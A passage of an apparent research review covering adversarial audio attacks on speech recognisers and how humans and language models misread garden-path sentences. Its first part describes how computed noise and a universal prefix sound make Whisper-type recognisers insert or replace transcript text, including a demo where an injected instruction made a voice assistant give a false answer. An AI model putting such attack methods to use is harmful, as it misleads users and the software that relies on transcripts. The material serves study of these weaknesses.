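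This brings adversarial audio closer to ordinary variation in pronunciation, since even the same person stresses and stretches a sentence differently from day to day. The exact faint noise that Carlini and Wagner computed would almost never occur by accident, but an unusual intonation might. The errors in *SMACK* therefore have something in common with Alexa's errors for particular accents, except that an attacker has deliberately searched for a pronunciation that causes an error.

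Such errors may also be harder to prevent. A recogniser that treated strange intonation as a sign of tampering would reject some real speakers, quite possibly those whose speech it already recognises poorly. Some altered recordings may still differ from natural speech, however, because a computer that can try many combinations of pitch and timing may select one that hardly anyone would use.

### Forecasting what a speaker will say

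All these attacks start from a finished recording. Interfering with a live conversation is harder, because the disturbance must be ready before the speaker says the words it is meant to disturb. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem by having a language model predict the next words.

The researchers aimed only to spoil the transcript, not to produce a particular sentence. A recogniser first transcribes the opening seconds of the speech. Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, then predicts how the text will continue, and a neural network uses the sound, the transcript and the prediction to generate three seconds of noise. The researchers trained and tested the system on recordings of people reading aloud. The noise had a hundredth of the energy of the speech it covered.

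The target was Wav2Vec 2.0, a recogniser that, like DeepSpeech, assigns probabilities to letters for each slice of audio. Its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken, rose from 2.05 per cent to as much as 35.63 per cent. Random noise of the same loudness made almost no difference. Under the same conditions, an earlier method that used only the sound raised the error rate to 12.23 per cent.

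That best result assumes the noise can start as soon as the attacker stops listening, but the system took 0.6 seconds on average to generate the noise. The table averages the published word error rates over four lengths of opening speech. The middle column is for the same system without the transcript and forecast.

| Delay before the noise starts | Noise based on sound alone | Noise based on sound and words |
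|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 27.9% |
| Half a second | 17.1% | 19.2% |
| One second | 14.2% | 17.0% |

With a realistic delay, the words add only two or three percentage points to the error rate. A system that causes errors in one word in five is still a serious nuisance, but most of those errors come from the sound.

The forecast's accuracy is also unlikely to explain why it helps. When the researchers replaced the forecast with the recogniser's transcript of what the speaker actually said next, the attack got weaker in 9 of the 12 conditions. If the benefit came from knowing what the speaker was about to say, the transcript should have helped more than a guess. Xie and colleagues conclude that having some text matters, but that the forecast does not need to match the speech. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their claim that the attack succeeds "by knowing more".

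Expectations about words may help the recogniser more than they help the attacker. The researchers tested the noise designed for Wav2Vec 2.0 on two other recognisers. HuBERT, which has a similar design, reached a word error rate of up to 19 per cent. A small version of Whisper stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4 per cent. Whisper builds on the text it has already written, so it may have filled in the damaged stretch from the surrounding words. But it was also trained on different data and receives the sound in a different form, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The researchers did not play any of the noise through the air.

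### One sound for any speech

Whisper's resistance applies to noise made for a different recogniser. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) computed sounds for Whisper itself, and these worked well. Their method puts a single sound of about a second before the speech. The sound has the same effect whatever the speaker says, so there is no need to predict the words.

This can work because the recogniser builds on the text it has already written. The first sounds in a recording strongly influence the first words of the transcript, and these influence the rest. The researchers aimed to insert a sentence at the start and leave the rest of the transcript intact, to replace the whole transcript, or to make it useless. To replace it, they used a sound that leads the recogniser to write the chosen sentence and then stop, so it never transcribes what the person said. Liu and colleagues credit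 the underlying principle to Raina and colleagues, who had already found a 0.64-second sound that made Whisper produce an empty transcript more than 97 per cent of the time.

They tested 13 open-source recognisers and computed a separate sound for each combination of recogniser and aim. When they fed the audio in as files, inserting a sentence worked 97.6 per cent of the time on average. Replacing the transcript worked 93.4 per cent of the time on the eight recognisers where they tried it. Attempts to ruin the transcript produced an average word error rate of 118 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent because extra words count as errors.

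The loudspeaker results matter more, because Carlini and Wagner's recordings failed when played through a loudspeaker. Across tests in an office, a flat and a car, inserting a sentence worked 91.5 per cent of the time and replacing the transcript worked 89.5 per cent. The lowest rates, 76.7 and 73.3 per cent, came from one recogniser in a car travelling at 40 to 50 miles an hour. The attack also worked on spontaneous speech from five people whose voices the researchers had not used to compute the sounds.

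These results are much better than those of 2018, but in the indoor tests the loudspeaker was only 10 to 20 centimetres from the laptop picking up the sound. The tests covered only three of the 13 recognisers and only English speech. The attacker still needs full access to the recogniser, though this is less of an obstacle now that developers build products on openly available recognisers such as Whisper, which an attacker can also download.

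Liu and colleagues shaped the sound to resemble either a phone notification or a car horn, and asked people to rate recordings from 1 to 5. Genuine noises scored 4.1 for naturalness, and the altered ones between 2.4 and 2.9. For how unusual they seemed, the genuine noises scored 1.7 and the altered ones between 2.8 and 3.4. The researchers consider the altered sounds plausible as background noise, but the ratings suggest that people can hear something wrong with them. Someone busy talking might still not care about a strange beep.

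In two demonstrations, the error affected other software. In one, a person asked an open-source voice assistant for the capital of the United States. The sound had inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer, and the assistant replied that it was Albuquerque. In the other, a note-taking program received the sentence "Next week's meeting is cancelled", which nobody had said, and included it in its summary of the meeting. These are single cases, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

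During the first demonstration, the video-call software Zoom was transcribing the same room and wrote down only the person's question. This suggests that a sound computed for one recogniser may have no effect on another, as with Xie and colleagues' noise and Whisper. The researchers take it as confirmation that people would not hear the inserted words, but Zoom's transcript is evidence about its recogniser, not about human hearing.

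Two of the 13 recognisers generate their transcripts with the kind of network used in large language models, which makes them the most similar to an audio language model. When the researchers used audio files, inserting a sentence worked on both at least 99.9 per cent of the time. But both still produce a transcript, so an audio language model that goes straight from sound to action would not necessarily be as easy to control.

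Liu and colleagues suggest that people could also use such sounds benignly, playing them to stop unauthorised devices from transcribing their conversations.

### Lack of understanding, or different evidence?

A recogniser can transcribe an altered recording of a remark about the weather as a request to open a website, a mistake that no person who heard the remark clearly would make. This may mean that recognisers do not understand speech at all. Or they may be responding to real differences in the sound that people ignore, in which case the fault is closer to one of hearing than of understanding.

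The experiments of 2015 and 2016 count against treating such errors as proof that a system does not understand language. The phones often transcribed the right words when people did not, because the distortion had removed cues that people need and kept those that the recogniser used. One listener heard "cookie coo coo", but that mistake does not show that the listener did not understand English. Vaidya and colleagues describe the problem as a gap between human and machine recognition, in which either can recognise words that the other misses.

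Other results also point to particular features of the sound. Wav2Vec 2.0 was barely affected by random noise but strongly affected by computed noise of the same loudness, and part of that effect carried over to HuBERT. The two networks were trained differently, so they probably share this weakness because both learned to rely on something similar. The effect did not carry over to Whisper, which suggests that not every recogniser learns to rely on it.

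It would help to know what these features are. Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, report regular phonetic patterns in altered recordings. Vowels shift towards the neutral sound at the start of "about", and some consonants change into others. The changes would then be a kind of slurred pronunciation, which would fit the features explanation well.

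Dar and colleagues instead report whether software could still recognise the speaker. They altered recordings of up to 109 people so that DeepSpeech would transcribe 16 different phrases. When the target was "yes", two speaker-recognition systems matched every altered recording to the right person. For one long sentence full of awkward consonants, the rates fell to 44 and 72 per cent. This shows that the changes disturb more than the features that determine the words. But the hardest phrases were also among the longest, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from phonetics. They tested only one transcription system, DeepSpeech, and do not report how often each sound turned into another.

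An older explanation concerns the network's calculations rather than the features of speech. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that image classifiers respond almost linearly to small changes, so thousands of tiny changes in the right direction add up to a large effect. Carlini and Wagner tested this on DeepSpeech. Altering a recording in the single most promising direction brought the output closer to the target transcript at first, but the benefit soon levelled off well short of it. They could reach the target only by recalculating the direction many times, so linearity alone does not seem to be a sufficient explanation for speech.

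If these errors come from a lack of knowledge about language, as one view holds, a recogniser with a stronger language model should be much harder to fool. *GhostPrefix* offers a fairly direct comparison, because it tests two forms of one family of recognisers that share the same component for analysing sound. One form picks letters for each slice of sound, and the other writes its text with a language model. Inserting a sentence worked between 99.5 and 100 per cent of the time on both. More knowledge of language did not help against a sound computed for that recogniser, although it may have helped Whisper against noise computed for another.

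Adversarial audio is a poor test of whether recognisers understand speech, because the error can arise before meaning is involved. This does not show that they do understand it. Bispham's banking skill is better evidence of a failure to understand, since it had an accurate transcript of a question about ice-cream and still gave a bank balance. The note-taking program's language model, by contrast, summarised a transcript that contained a false but ordinary sentence, and a person who had only the transcript would probably have believed that sentence too.

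## Garden-path sentences and the readings language models give them

People also misread accurate text, and garden-path sentences cause this fairly reliably. Psychologists have studied these sentences since the 1970s, so researchers can compare language models' errors with decades of data on human readers.

### One sentence, word by word

In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the first clause could end at "hunted", because the verb can take an object but doesn't need one. When readers reach "the deer", they can take it as the object of "hunted" or the subject of a new clause. Late closure, the preference for continuing the current phrase, favours the object, as does the knowledge that people hunt deer, so readers at this point understand that the man is hunting the deer.

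The later verb "ran" needs a subject, and only "the deer" can fill that role, so "the deer" can't be the object of "hunted" after all. Strictly, the sentence means only that a man was hunting something while a deer ran into the woods.

A comma after "hunted" prevents the error by closing the clause before "the deer". In speech, a pause can do the same. A speech recogniser that omits punctuation loses the pause, so a sentence that everyone in the room understood easily could still mislead a language model that receives only the transcript.

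Accounts differ on what a reader has in mind between "deer" and "ran". In the one that the linguist Lyn Frazier developed in the late 1970s, the reader builds a single parse (one grouping of the words into phrases), keeps it until it fails, and then repairs it. In rival accounts, the reader holds several parses at once, ranked by probability, and "ran" rules out the most probable one. Daniel Jurafsky's 1996 version limits how many parses a reader can hold, so the reader may have already dropped the correct one before reaching "ran".

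### Surprisal, with an example

The ranked accounts suggest a way to calculate how difficult a word should be. Its surprisal is

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it).

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and each extra bit means that the word was half as probable. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. Surprisal theory holds that the time a reader needs for a word rises in proportion to its surprisal.

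Suppose a reader who has reached "the deer" gives the object parse a probability of 95 per cent and the new-clause parse 5 per cent. "Ran" cannot come next under the object parse and has a 2 per cent chance of coming next under the new-clause parse. These numbers are invented.

| | Without the comma | With the comma |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that "the deer" starts a new clause | 0.05 | 1 |
| Probability of "ran" if it does | 0.02 | 0.02 |
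| Overall probability of "ran" | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Surprisal of "ran" | 10.0 bits | 5.6 bits |

Leaving out the comma adds 4.3 bits to the surprisal of "ran". This increase depends only on the probability the reader still gave the correct parse, which here is 0.05 (−log₂ 0.05 ≈ 4.3). A reader who strictly followed Frazier's account would have given that parse zero probability, so the surprisal of "ran" would be infinite. Her account therefore needs a separate repair step to explain how readers get to the end of the sentence.

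### Why language models are less surprised than people

Researchers can compare a language model's surprisal for a word with human reading times. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) describes the largest such comparison, which Huang and colleagues published in 2024. About 2,000 people read sentences by pressing a key to reveal each word. Huang and colleagues compared three kinds of garden-path sentence with versions that an extra word or comma made unambiguous.

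| Garden-path sentence | What removes the ambiguity | Slowdown in people |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained calm | "who was" before "fed" | Largest |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm | A comma after "attacked" | Middle |
| The girl found the lamb remained calm | "that" after "found" | Smallest |

(In the first sentence, somebody fed the lamb to the girl.)

For sentences like the first, people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read the disambiguating word and the two after it. These words were also less predictable for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with surprisal about 4 bits higher than in the unambiguous version. But in ordinary sentences, each bit of GPT-2's surprisal goes with only about 2 extra milliseconds of reading, so 4 bits predict a delay of about 8 milliseconds. The actual delay was nearly 40 times as long.

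Small corrections can't close this gap. At 2 milliseconds per bit, a 300-millisecond delay needs 150 bits, so the words would have to be 2¹⁵⁰ (about 10⁴⁵) times less probable than in the unambiguous version. Timkey and colleagues add that models of many other designs also predict too small a delay.

One explanation is that a language model keeps more parses available than a person can. If readers have dropped the correct parse before "remained" arrives, the word should be far less predictable for them than for a model that still has that parse. Timkey and colleagues tested this with recurrent neural network grammars, which predict a sentence's phrase structure along with its words. Researchers can set how many parses these models keep, which they can't do with GPT-2, and the team tried 12 limits between 1 and 1,000.

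Fewer parses generally produced larger garden-path effects, but a limit of one produced the smallest. With only one parse, the models analysed both versions of a sentence badly, so "remained" was about equally surprising in each. Limits between 2 and 10 worked best, but the predicted delays were still far shorter than the human ones.

The researchers then removed every parse that contained the correct reading, so the models had only misleading parses left. The predicted delay was still far too small. The models still gave "remained" some probability under a parse that makes it ungrammatical, whereas "ran" had none in the invented example above. Reading times for ordinary sentences also count against the hypothesis, because the models fitted them best when they kept many parses. One fixed limit on human memory cannot easily explain both results.

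Timkey and colleagues conclude that a full explanation probably needs an extra process such as reanalysis, which means going back and rebuilding the parse. They cite an eye-tracking study by Timkey and others in which surprisal accounted for the delay when readers kept going, but badly underestimated how often they looked back. This supports the repair step in Frazier's account, but it doesn't show that readers hold only one parse, because a reader with three wrong parses would also have to go back.

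Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, measure how far a new word changes the probabilities of the parses, rather than how probable the word was. In the invented example, "ran" moves the new-clause parse from 5 per cent to 100, an update of 4.3 bits. The other 5.6 bits of its surprisal come from not knowing which verb would appear. A rarer verb such as "bolted" would raise the surprisal but leave the update unchanged. Measuring the update separately allows for the possibility that a bit of update slows a reader more than a bit of ordinary surprise.

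Write q(x) for the probability of a parse x before the word and p(x) for its probability afterwards. The size of the update is

D = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ p(x) × (p(x)/q(x))^(α − 1),

where Σ means adding up over all parses. This is known as a Rényi divergence. The constant α sets how much the measure concentrates on the most probable parses. It makes no difference in the example, where only one parse survives "ran", but it does when several survive.

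To get the probabilities, Zhou and colleagues trained a parser to predict the structure of a whole sentence from its opening words, and compared the updates to its predictions with the reading times from the 2024 study. Of the measures they tested, only theirs ranked the three kinds of garden path in the same order of difficulty as human readers did. Ordinary surprisal wrongly predicted that the "fed" sentences would be about as easy as the "found" ones.

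Getting the order right is encouraging but modest evidence, since three kinds of sentence can be ordered in only six ways. The researchers report that another common way of drawing the parse trees often failed to match the human pattern, so the success depends partly on how the trees are drawn. The measure still underpredicted the delays, and it could not explain why some sentences are harder than others of the same kind.

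The gap may not be permanent. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) cites work in which Yoshida and colleagues closed it with suitably trained models. Either way, reading time measures how much trouble a word like "ran" causes, not whether the reader finishes with the right reading.

### What people believe afterwards

In 2001, Christianson and colleagues asked people who had just read garden-path sentences questions like "Did the man hunt the deer?" Readers often answered yes, and they did so more often after a garden-path sentence than after a reordered version such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". They also understood that the deer ran, so they had kept the rejected reading alongside the correct one, although the grammar doesn't allow both. In a 2009 study by Patson and colleagues, people who paraphrased "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly"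 often wrote that the boy washed the dog and the dog barked.

One explanation is that both parses stay in memory and compete. Another is that people usually settle for a good-enough interpretation without checking it against every word.

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) point out in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* that the accurate answer to the question about the deer is "not necessarily". The man may well have been hunting that deer, but the sentence doesn't specify what he hunted. Like earlier researchers, they still counted "no" as correct and "yes" as wrong. The sentence about the boy and the dog is a cleaner test, because "the boy washed" without an object means that he washed himself, so the answer is no.

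Amouyal and colleagues varied the sentences in three ways to find out what causes the wrong answers. They reversed the clauses, which removes the garden path. They replaced the deer with something a man is unlikely to hunt, such as a child. They also compared verbs like "hunted", which suggest an object, with verbs like "washed", which make complete sense without one. This gave 228 sentences, each with two possible questions, one about the misreading and an easy one such as "Did the deer run into the woods?"

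Ten native English speakers answered each of the 456 combinations. Each person saw only one sentence, so nobody could learn from earlier sentences to expect a misleading one. The words appeared one at a time for 0.4 seconds each. People answered 95.4 per cent of the easy questions correctly but only 37.0 per cent of the questions about the misreading.

All three changes mattered, but plausibility mattered more than the garden path. For sentences with plausible objects and verbs like "hunted", the difference between the two clause orders narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers' later study gives the figures as 13.3 per cent correct for the garden path and 19.1 per cent for the reordered version. Four out of five people said that the man hunted the deer even when nothing in the sentence had misled them. They were probably inferring what was likely to have happened, and late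 closure can explain only a small part of their answers. With verbs like "washed", the garden path made a much clearer difference.

### Putting the questions to language models

Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models*, looked for lingering misreadings in GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Flan-T5 and RoBERTa, all now old. Amouyal and colleagues summarise the result as human-like errors. Zhou and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that the models' internal states at least sometimes reflect a change of parse.

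Amouyal and colleagues gave their own questions to a much larger set of models, along with a few solved examples without garden paths. They asked each question with eight variants of the prompt and averaged the probability the model gave to the correct answer. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, at 78 per cent, followed by Google's Gemma-2-27B at 74. Both beat the human score of 37 per cent, but the comparison favours the models because they had the whole sentence available when they answered, while the people could not look back at it.

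The models' errors followed the human pattern. They did worse on garden-path sentences than on reordered sentences, and worse when the object was plausible. The garden path made the biggest difference with verbs like "washed". Larger models also matched people more closely on which individual sentences were hard.

Two other tests give better evidence of misparsing than a yes-or-no question, which can't distinguish a wrong parse from a sensible guess about the deer. In one, models had to split each sentence into two shorter ones, which requires deciding where "the deer" belongs. Nearly all scored above 90 per cent on the reordered sentences, and all did worse on the garden paths. In the other, the image generator DALL-E 3 drew the sentences. For "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" it drew a boy washing a dog, but it drew the reordered sentence correctly.

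### Results by sentence type and model size

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) extended the comparison to 31 models and seven kinds of difficult sentence. Four of the kinds are garden paths, and the others are hard for different reasons, such as piled-up clauses or several negatives. The study also includes a version of each sentence without the difficulty, such as "The chef which was hired last month worked overtime".

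The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and for GPT-5, the strongest model in the study when it had time to reason. Users can't turn off reasoning in OpenAI's reasoning models, so the researchers compared a low setting with a high one. The last column is the score at the low setting plus the gain they reported.

| Example and question | People | GPT-5, low | GPT-5, low, easier version | GPT-5, high |
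|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. Did the man hunt the deer? | 13.3 | 32 | 27 | 87 |
| The complex houses married soldiers. Are there complex houses? | 18.5 | 45 | 80 | 81 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. Did the policeman see the lights? | 29.7 | 45 | 53 | 92 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. Did the chef hire someone? | 41.7 | 65 | 98 | 94 |
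| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. Can you ignore head injuries? | 28.0 | 83 | 94 | 82 |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. Who did the student like? | 32.3 | 98 | 95 | 98 |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. Did the barber climb the mountain? | 36.9 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

At the low setting, GPT-5 averaged 46.8 per cent on the four garden paths in the upper rows and 93.7 per cent on the other three kinds. o1-preview's earlier average of 78 per cent included the reordered and implausible sentences, so GPT-5's 32 per cent for the hunter doesn't mean that models have got worse.

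Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that the piled-up clauses strain working memory, which language models have plenty of, while a garden path requires the reader to discard a wrong interpretation. They have not tested this.

The easier versions complicate that explanation. GPT-5 did slightly worse on "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" than on the garden-path version, even though the easier sentence has no wrong parse to discard. Like most people, it seems to have inferred that the man was hunting the deer. On the chef sentence, however, GPT-5 rose from 65 to 98 per cent correct when "which was" removed the ambiguity, so the garden path had caused about a third of its answers to be wrong. It caused a similar loss on "The complex houses married soldiers", in which "houses" is the verb. An average over all four kinds of sentence therefore mixes misparsing with inferences that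 many people would defend.

The effect of model size is clearest within one family, here Qwen-3, a set of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The sizes below are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. "Chef" and "hunter" each stand for all the sentences of that type.

| Qwen-3 model | Chef | Chef, easier version | Chef, with reasoning | Hunter | Hunter, easier version |
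|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 | 46 | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| 1.7 | 32 | 60 | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| 4 | 18 | 58 | 35 | 3 | 15 |
| 8 | 38 | 74 | 61 | 28 | 22 |
| 14 | 34 | 79 | 69 | 12 | 12 |
| 32 | 53 | 86 | 78 | 5 | 9 |

The smallest model's lead over most of the larger ones on the hunter sentence is misleading. Guessing would score 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question, so a score of 36 may reflect little more than uncertainty, while a score of 3 means the model confidently answered yes. The smallest model also did equally well on both versions of the sentence, so it seems not to have detected the difference in structure.

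On the chef sentences, larger models did better on the easier version but did not improve steadily on the garden-path version. Amouyal and colleagues found no clear effect of size on any structure. With reasoning switched on, however, scores on the chef sentences rise with each increase in model size, from 6 per cent to 78 per cent. Reasoning made the two smallest models worse and all the others better. The researchers ran each question only once with reasoning, so small differences between models of neighbouring sizes mean little, but the overall trend is large. Reasoning barely changed the 32-billion model's results on the hunter sentences, which again suggests that its "yes" is an inference rather than a slip.

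Ding found that structure still influences some models' answers about the hunter. Ding tested open models and added the comma instead of reversing the clauses, which leaves every word in place. Without the comma, the models were much more likely to say that the man hunted the deer. Like people, they were also more likely to say this when more words came between "hunted" and "ran". Ding did not test GPT-5, so these results do not contradict the earlier finding about it. Ding is mainly concerned with how such rejected readings influence what a model writes next.

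### Whether a model holds both readings

None of these tests show what happens inside a model before it reads "ran". In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) looked inside two small models, Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into many features, each tending to respond to one recognisable pattern. In Pythia, for example, one feature responded to the ends of subordinate clauses and another to nouns that are grammatical objects.

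Hanna and Mueller gave language models openings such as "After the politician signed the bill". If a model predicts a comma next, it has probably treated "the bill" as the object of "signed". If it predicts "was", it has treated "the bill" as the subject of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller estimated how much switching off each of the model's features would change this preference. They then strengthened or weakened selected features to check that the preferred reading changed as expected.

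Most active features supported one reading, but some supported the other at the same time. This resembles the ranked accounts more than Frazier's single parse. Many of the influential features concerned grammar, though others were crude, such as detectors for the word "the".

These features give an incomplete picture of even a small model. The researchers measured how well the features reproduce the model's preference; a perfect set would score 1. Theirs scored 0.20 for one kind of sentence and 3.48 for the other. The features influence the model's reading, but so does much that the set leaves out.

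Hanna and Mueller also asked the models follow-up questions about the sentences. The features that determined the reading had little influence on the answers. The models neither repaired their earlier parse nor built a new one. A model can therefore keep the correct reading available while predicting the next word and still answer a later question about the sentence incorrectly.

### Does misparsing show a lack of understanding?

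Understanding a sentence means working out who did what from how the words are grouped, even when the answer is unexpected. The people in these experiments saw each word for only 0.4 seconds, which excuses their mistakes, but the models were given the full sentence. At its low setting, GPT-5 was still wrong about the chef roughly a third of the time, although it could handle the construction, scoring 98 per cent when two small words marked it. A person who made that mistake with the sentence in view and no time limit would seem to be ignoring the grammar.

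Hanna and Mueller's result also suggests that small models, at least, may predict sentences well without understanding them, since the features that track grammar appear to have little to do with the models' answers. Errors that resemble human ones don't show that the models understand, because models learn from human writing. They could have picked up our expectations about men and deer without learning to set them aside as we can.

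The opposing argument starts with the 87 per cent of native speakers who failed to answer "no" about the hunter. If failing this test showed a lack of understanding, most native speakers would not understand English, which is absurd. The speakers who failed combined the words with what they know about hunting, and this is most of what understanding requires in ordinary conversation.

Being misled by a garden-path sentence also takes knowledge. To make "the deer" the object of "hunted", a reader has to know that "hunted" can take an object and that a noun phrase after such a verb is usually its object. The Qwen models fit this argument fairly well. The garden path lowered the smallest model's score on the chef sentences by only 6 points, but lowered the larger models' scores by between 28 and 45. On this view, the error is a sign of grammatical knowledge, and GPT-5's recovery at the high setting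 is much like a person reading the sentence a second time.

The second argument shows that misparsing a sentence doesn't imply a lack of understanding. It doesn't establish that the models understand, because the neural network grammars that Timkey and colleagues trained are also misled by garden-path sentences, and hardly anyone would say those grammars know what a lamb is. Whether a model recovers from its first misreading is better evidence of understanding than the misreading itself. When the models can see the whole sentence and have room to reason, GPT-5 gets 94 per cent of the chef questions right, while the Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters drops from 32 per cent to 12. If a person reread the sentence and still insisted that the chef had hired someone, a teacher would doubt that they knew the construction. The same doubt is reasonable about the small Qwen model and much less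 so about GPT-5.

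## Rejected readings that keep influencing a language model

The rejected reading of a garden-path sentence such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" can also affect what a reader says next. Van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues (2006), in *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences*, had people read such sentences and then complete a fragment such as "When the doctor was visiting", either giving the verb an object ("his patients") or leaving it without one. In the first of three experiments, people added an object 33.6 per cent of the time after a garden-path sentence, and 29.1 per cent after the same sentence with a comma that prevented the misreading.

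People tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered, which psychologists call structural priming. The verb in the sentence they read has no object with or without the comma, so the extra objects presumably come from the reading they rejected. The effect was small but appeared whether or not the fragment repeated the verb.

Readers seem to keep a misreading even after they repair the sentence's grammar. *Lingering misinterpretation in native and non-native sentence processing* (Fujita and Cunnings, 2020) describes two experiments by Slattery and colleagues that support this. In the first, readers slowed down at "himself" in a garden-path sentence where David's mother "gave himself" five days to reply. They could notice the mismatch only if they had correctly made her the subject. In the second, people who had read "While Frank dried off the truck" as the start of a garden-path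 sentence slowed down when the next sentence had Frank drying himself, which suggests they still thought he had dried the truck.

### Measuring what remains in a language model

Ding looked for the same effect in 24 open models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to a Llama model with 70 billion. The model reads a garden-path sentence, followed by the opening of an unrelated sentence about, say, a nurse and a baby. The measure is

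L = log P(While the nurse washed the baby) − log P(While the nurse washed, the baby).

Both probabilities take the earlier sentence into account. L is the logarithm of the odds that the model treats "the baby" as the object of "washed" rather than the start of a new clause. Ding uses natural logarithms, so L is in nats, and each extra nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Ding used four versions of the earlier sentence because comparing L after a garden-path sentence and after its comma version would not be enough. A model may copy the punctuation it has just read, and some verbs may make objects more likely later, even when nobody could misread the sentence. The values of L here are invented.

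| Earlier sentence | L |
|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | 1.6 |
| While the man slept the deer ran into the woods | 0.5 |
| While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods | 0.4 |
| While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods | 0.0 |

Without a comma, changing "slept" to "hunted" raises L by 1.1. With a comma, the same change raises L by 0.4, which must be due to the verb. The remaining 0.7 requires both a missing comma and a verb that can take an object, the combination that produces the misreading. Ding calls this 0.7 the residue.

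The real residue averaged 0.72 nats across the 22 models in the main experiment, which roughly doubles the odds of the object reading. A probability of 50 per cent, for example, would rise to 67 per cent. Ding compared this with "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", where the man does hunt the deer. That sentence had an effect of about 0.95 nats, so the rejected reading had 76 per cent as much influence as a reading that was never ruled out.

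The residue was positive in all 22 models, and clearly positive in all except one, which was among the smallest. The 70-billion-parameter Llama still had a residue of 0.52 nats, while the highest value, 1.16, came from a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. The residue also varied with the sentences tested. A set that Ding had held back for checking gave a median of 0.36 nats, and the sentences from Christianson and colleagues' 2001 study gave 1.05, so "roughly double" is an average over quite different results.

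The model might not have misread anything, and might only have learned that this writer leaves out commas after verbs like "hunted". Ding tested this by replacing "the deer" with "they", which cannot be an object ("While the man hunted they ran into the woods"). The garden-path sentence still had the larger effect, by 0.47 nats, so about two-thirds of the residue depends on a noun that could have been the object. Another control kept the words "hunted the deer" but used a passive clause to rule out the object reading ("While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods"). The typical model then showed only 12 per cent of the original residue, but the largest Llama showed 45 per cent, so in some strong models the sequence of words alone accounts for a good part of the effect.

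### The effect in generated text

Odds are only an indirect measure of what a model writes, so Ding also had 12 models continue fragments such as "While the nurse washed". In the same four-way comparison, the rejected reading raised the share of continuations with an object by an average of 5.0 percentage points.

This figure is very close to the human difference of 4.5 points, but the two aren't directly comparable because the human figure comes from the simple comparison with the comma version. That comparison gave the opposite result for most of the Llama and Qwen models. Garden-path sentences lowered the share of objects in the largest Llama's continuations by 17.6 points, because models that had just read a garden-path sentence often wrote another one. Up to 29 per cent of a model's continuations were sentences like "While the nurse washed the baby cried", in which "washed" has no object.

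When Ding left these out, the simple comparison was positive in all 12 models. But removing sentences without objects necessarily raises the share of sentences with objects, so the four-way comparison is better evidence. Van Gompel and colleagues didn't have this problem because their participants completed the fragments aloud and had no punctuation to copy.

### Where the rejected reading stays

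For each word, these models compute a set of numbers, called its states, from that word and the words before it. When they process later words, they can retrieve information from these states through attention, but they can't change them.

When the model reaches "the deer", it has read the same words as in the sentence where the man hunts the deer, so its states are the same. Reading "ran" later doesn't change them. The states at "ran into the woods" can reflect the correct reading, so when the model processes the next sentence, it has information available from both before and after the correction. The model's design doesn't determine which it will use.

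To test where the rejected reading's lingering influence comes from, Ding used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal states with states from a different input and measures how the output changes. Ding ran the garden-path sentence but replaced the states of "the deer" with those from the version with a comma, where the deer is already the subject. In a separate test, Ding replaced only the information from "ran into the woods" that the model could use when processing later text. If the influence on the next sentence comes from "the deer", the first replacement should remove it and the second should not.

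| States replaced | Residue left, nine models together | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the deer" | 37% | 1% | 1% |
| "ran into the woods" | 101% | 194% | 189% |

In the two largest models, almost all of the residue came from "the deer", although about a fifth of it could remain within the margins of error. The results were less clear in the other models, and one Qwen model with 8 billion parameters kept 71 per cent of the residue.

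Replacing states could also weaken the effect just by disrupting the model. To test this, Ding swapped in states for "the deer" that keep the misreading, taken from the same garden-path sentence with an extra sentence in front. Between 70 and 111 per cent of the residue remained, so most of the drop in the main test came from removing the object reading. A simple classifier used the states to identify whether a noun was an object or a subject with at least 96 per cent accuracy. But shifting the states in the direction that separates the two roles reduced the residue more than random shifts did in only three of seven models. Information about the noun's role seems to be spread beyond that one direction.

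### Learning from the correction

The residue nearly doubled in the two largest models when Ding replaced the states of "ran into the woods", which suggests that these states had been counteracting it. Ding found more evidence of this in the surprisal of "cried" in "While the nurse washed the baby cried". If the rejected reading were all that carried over, an earlier garden path should make "cried" more surprising. On average, the earlier garden path hardly raised the surprisal of "cried", and in four models it clearly lowered it.

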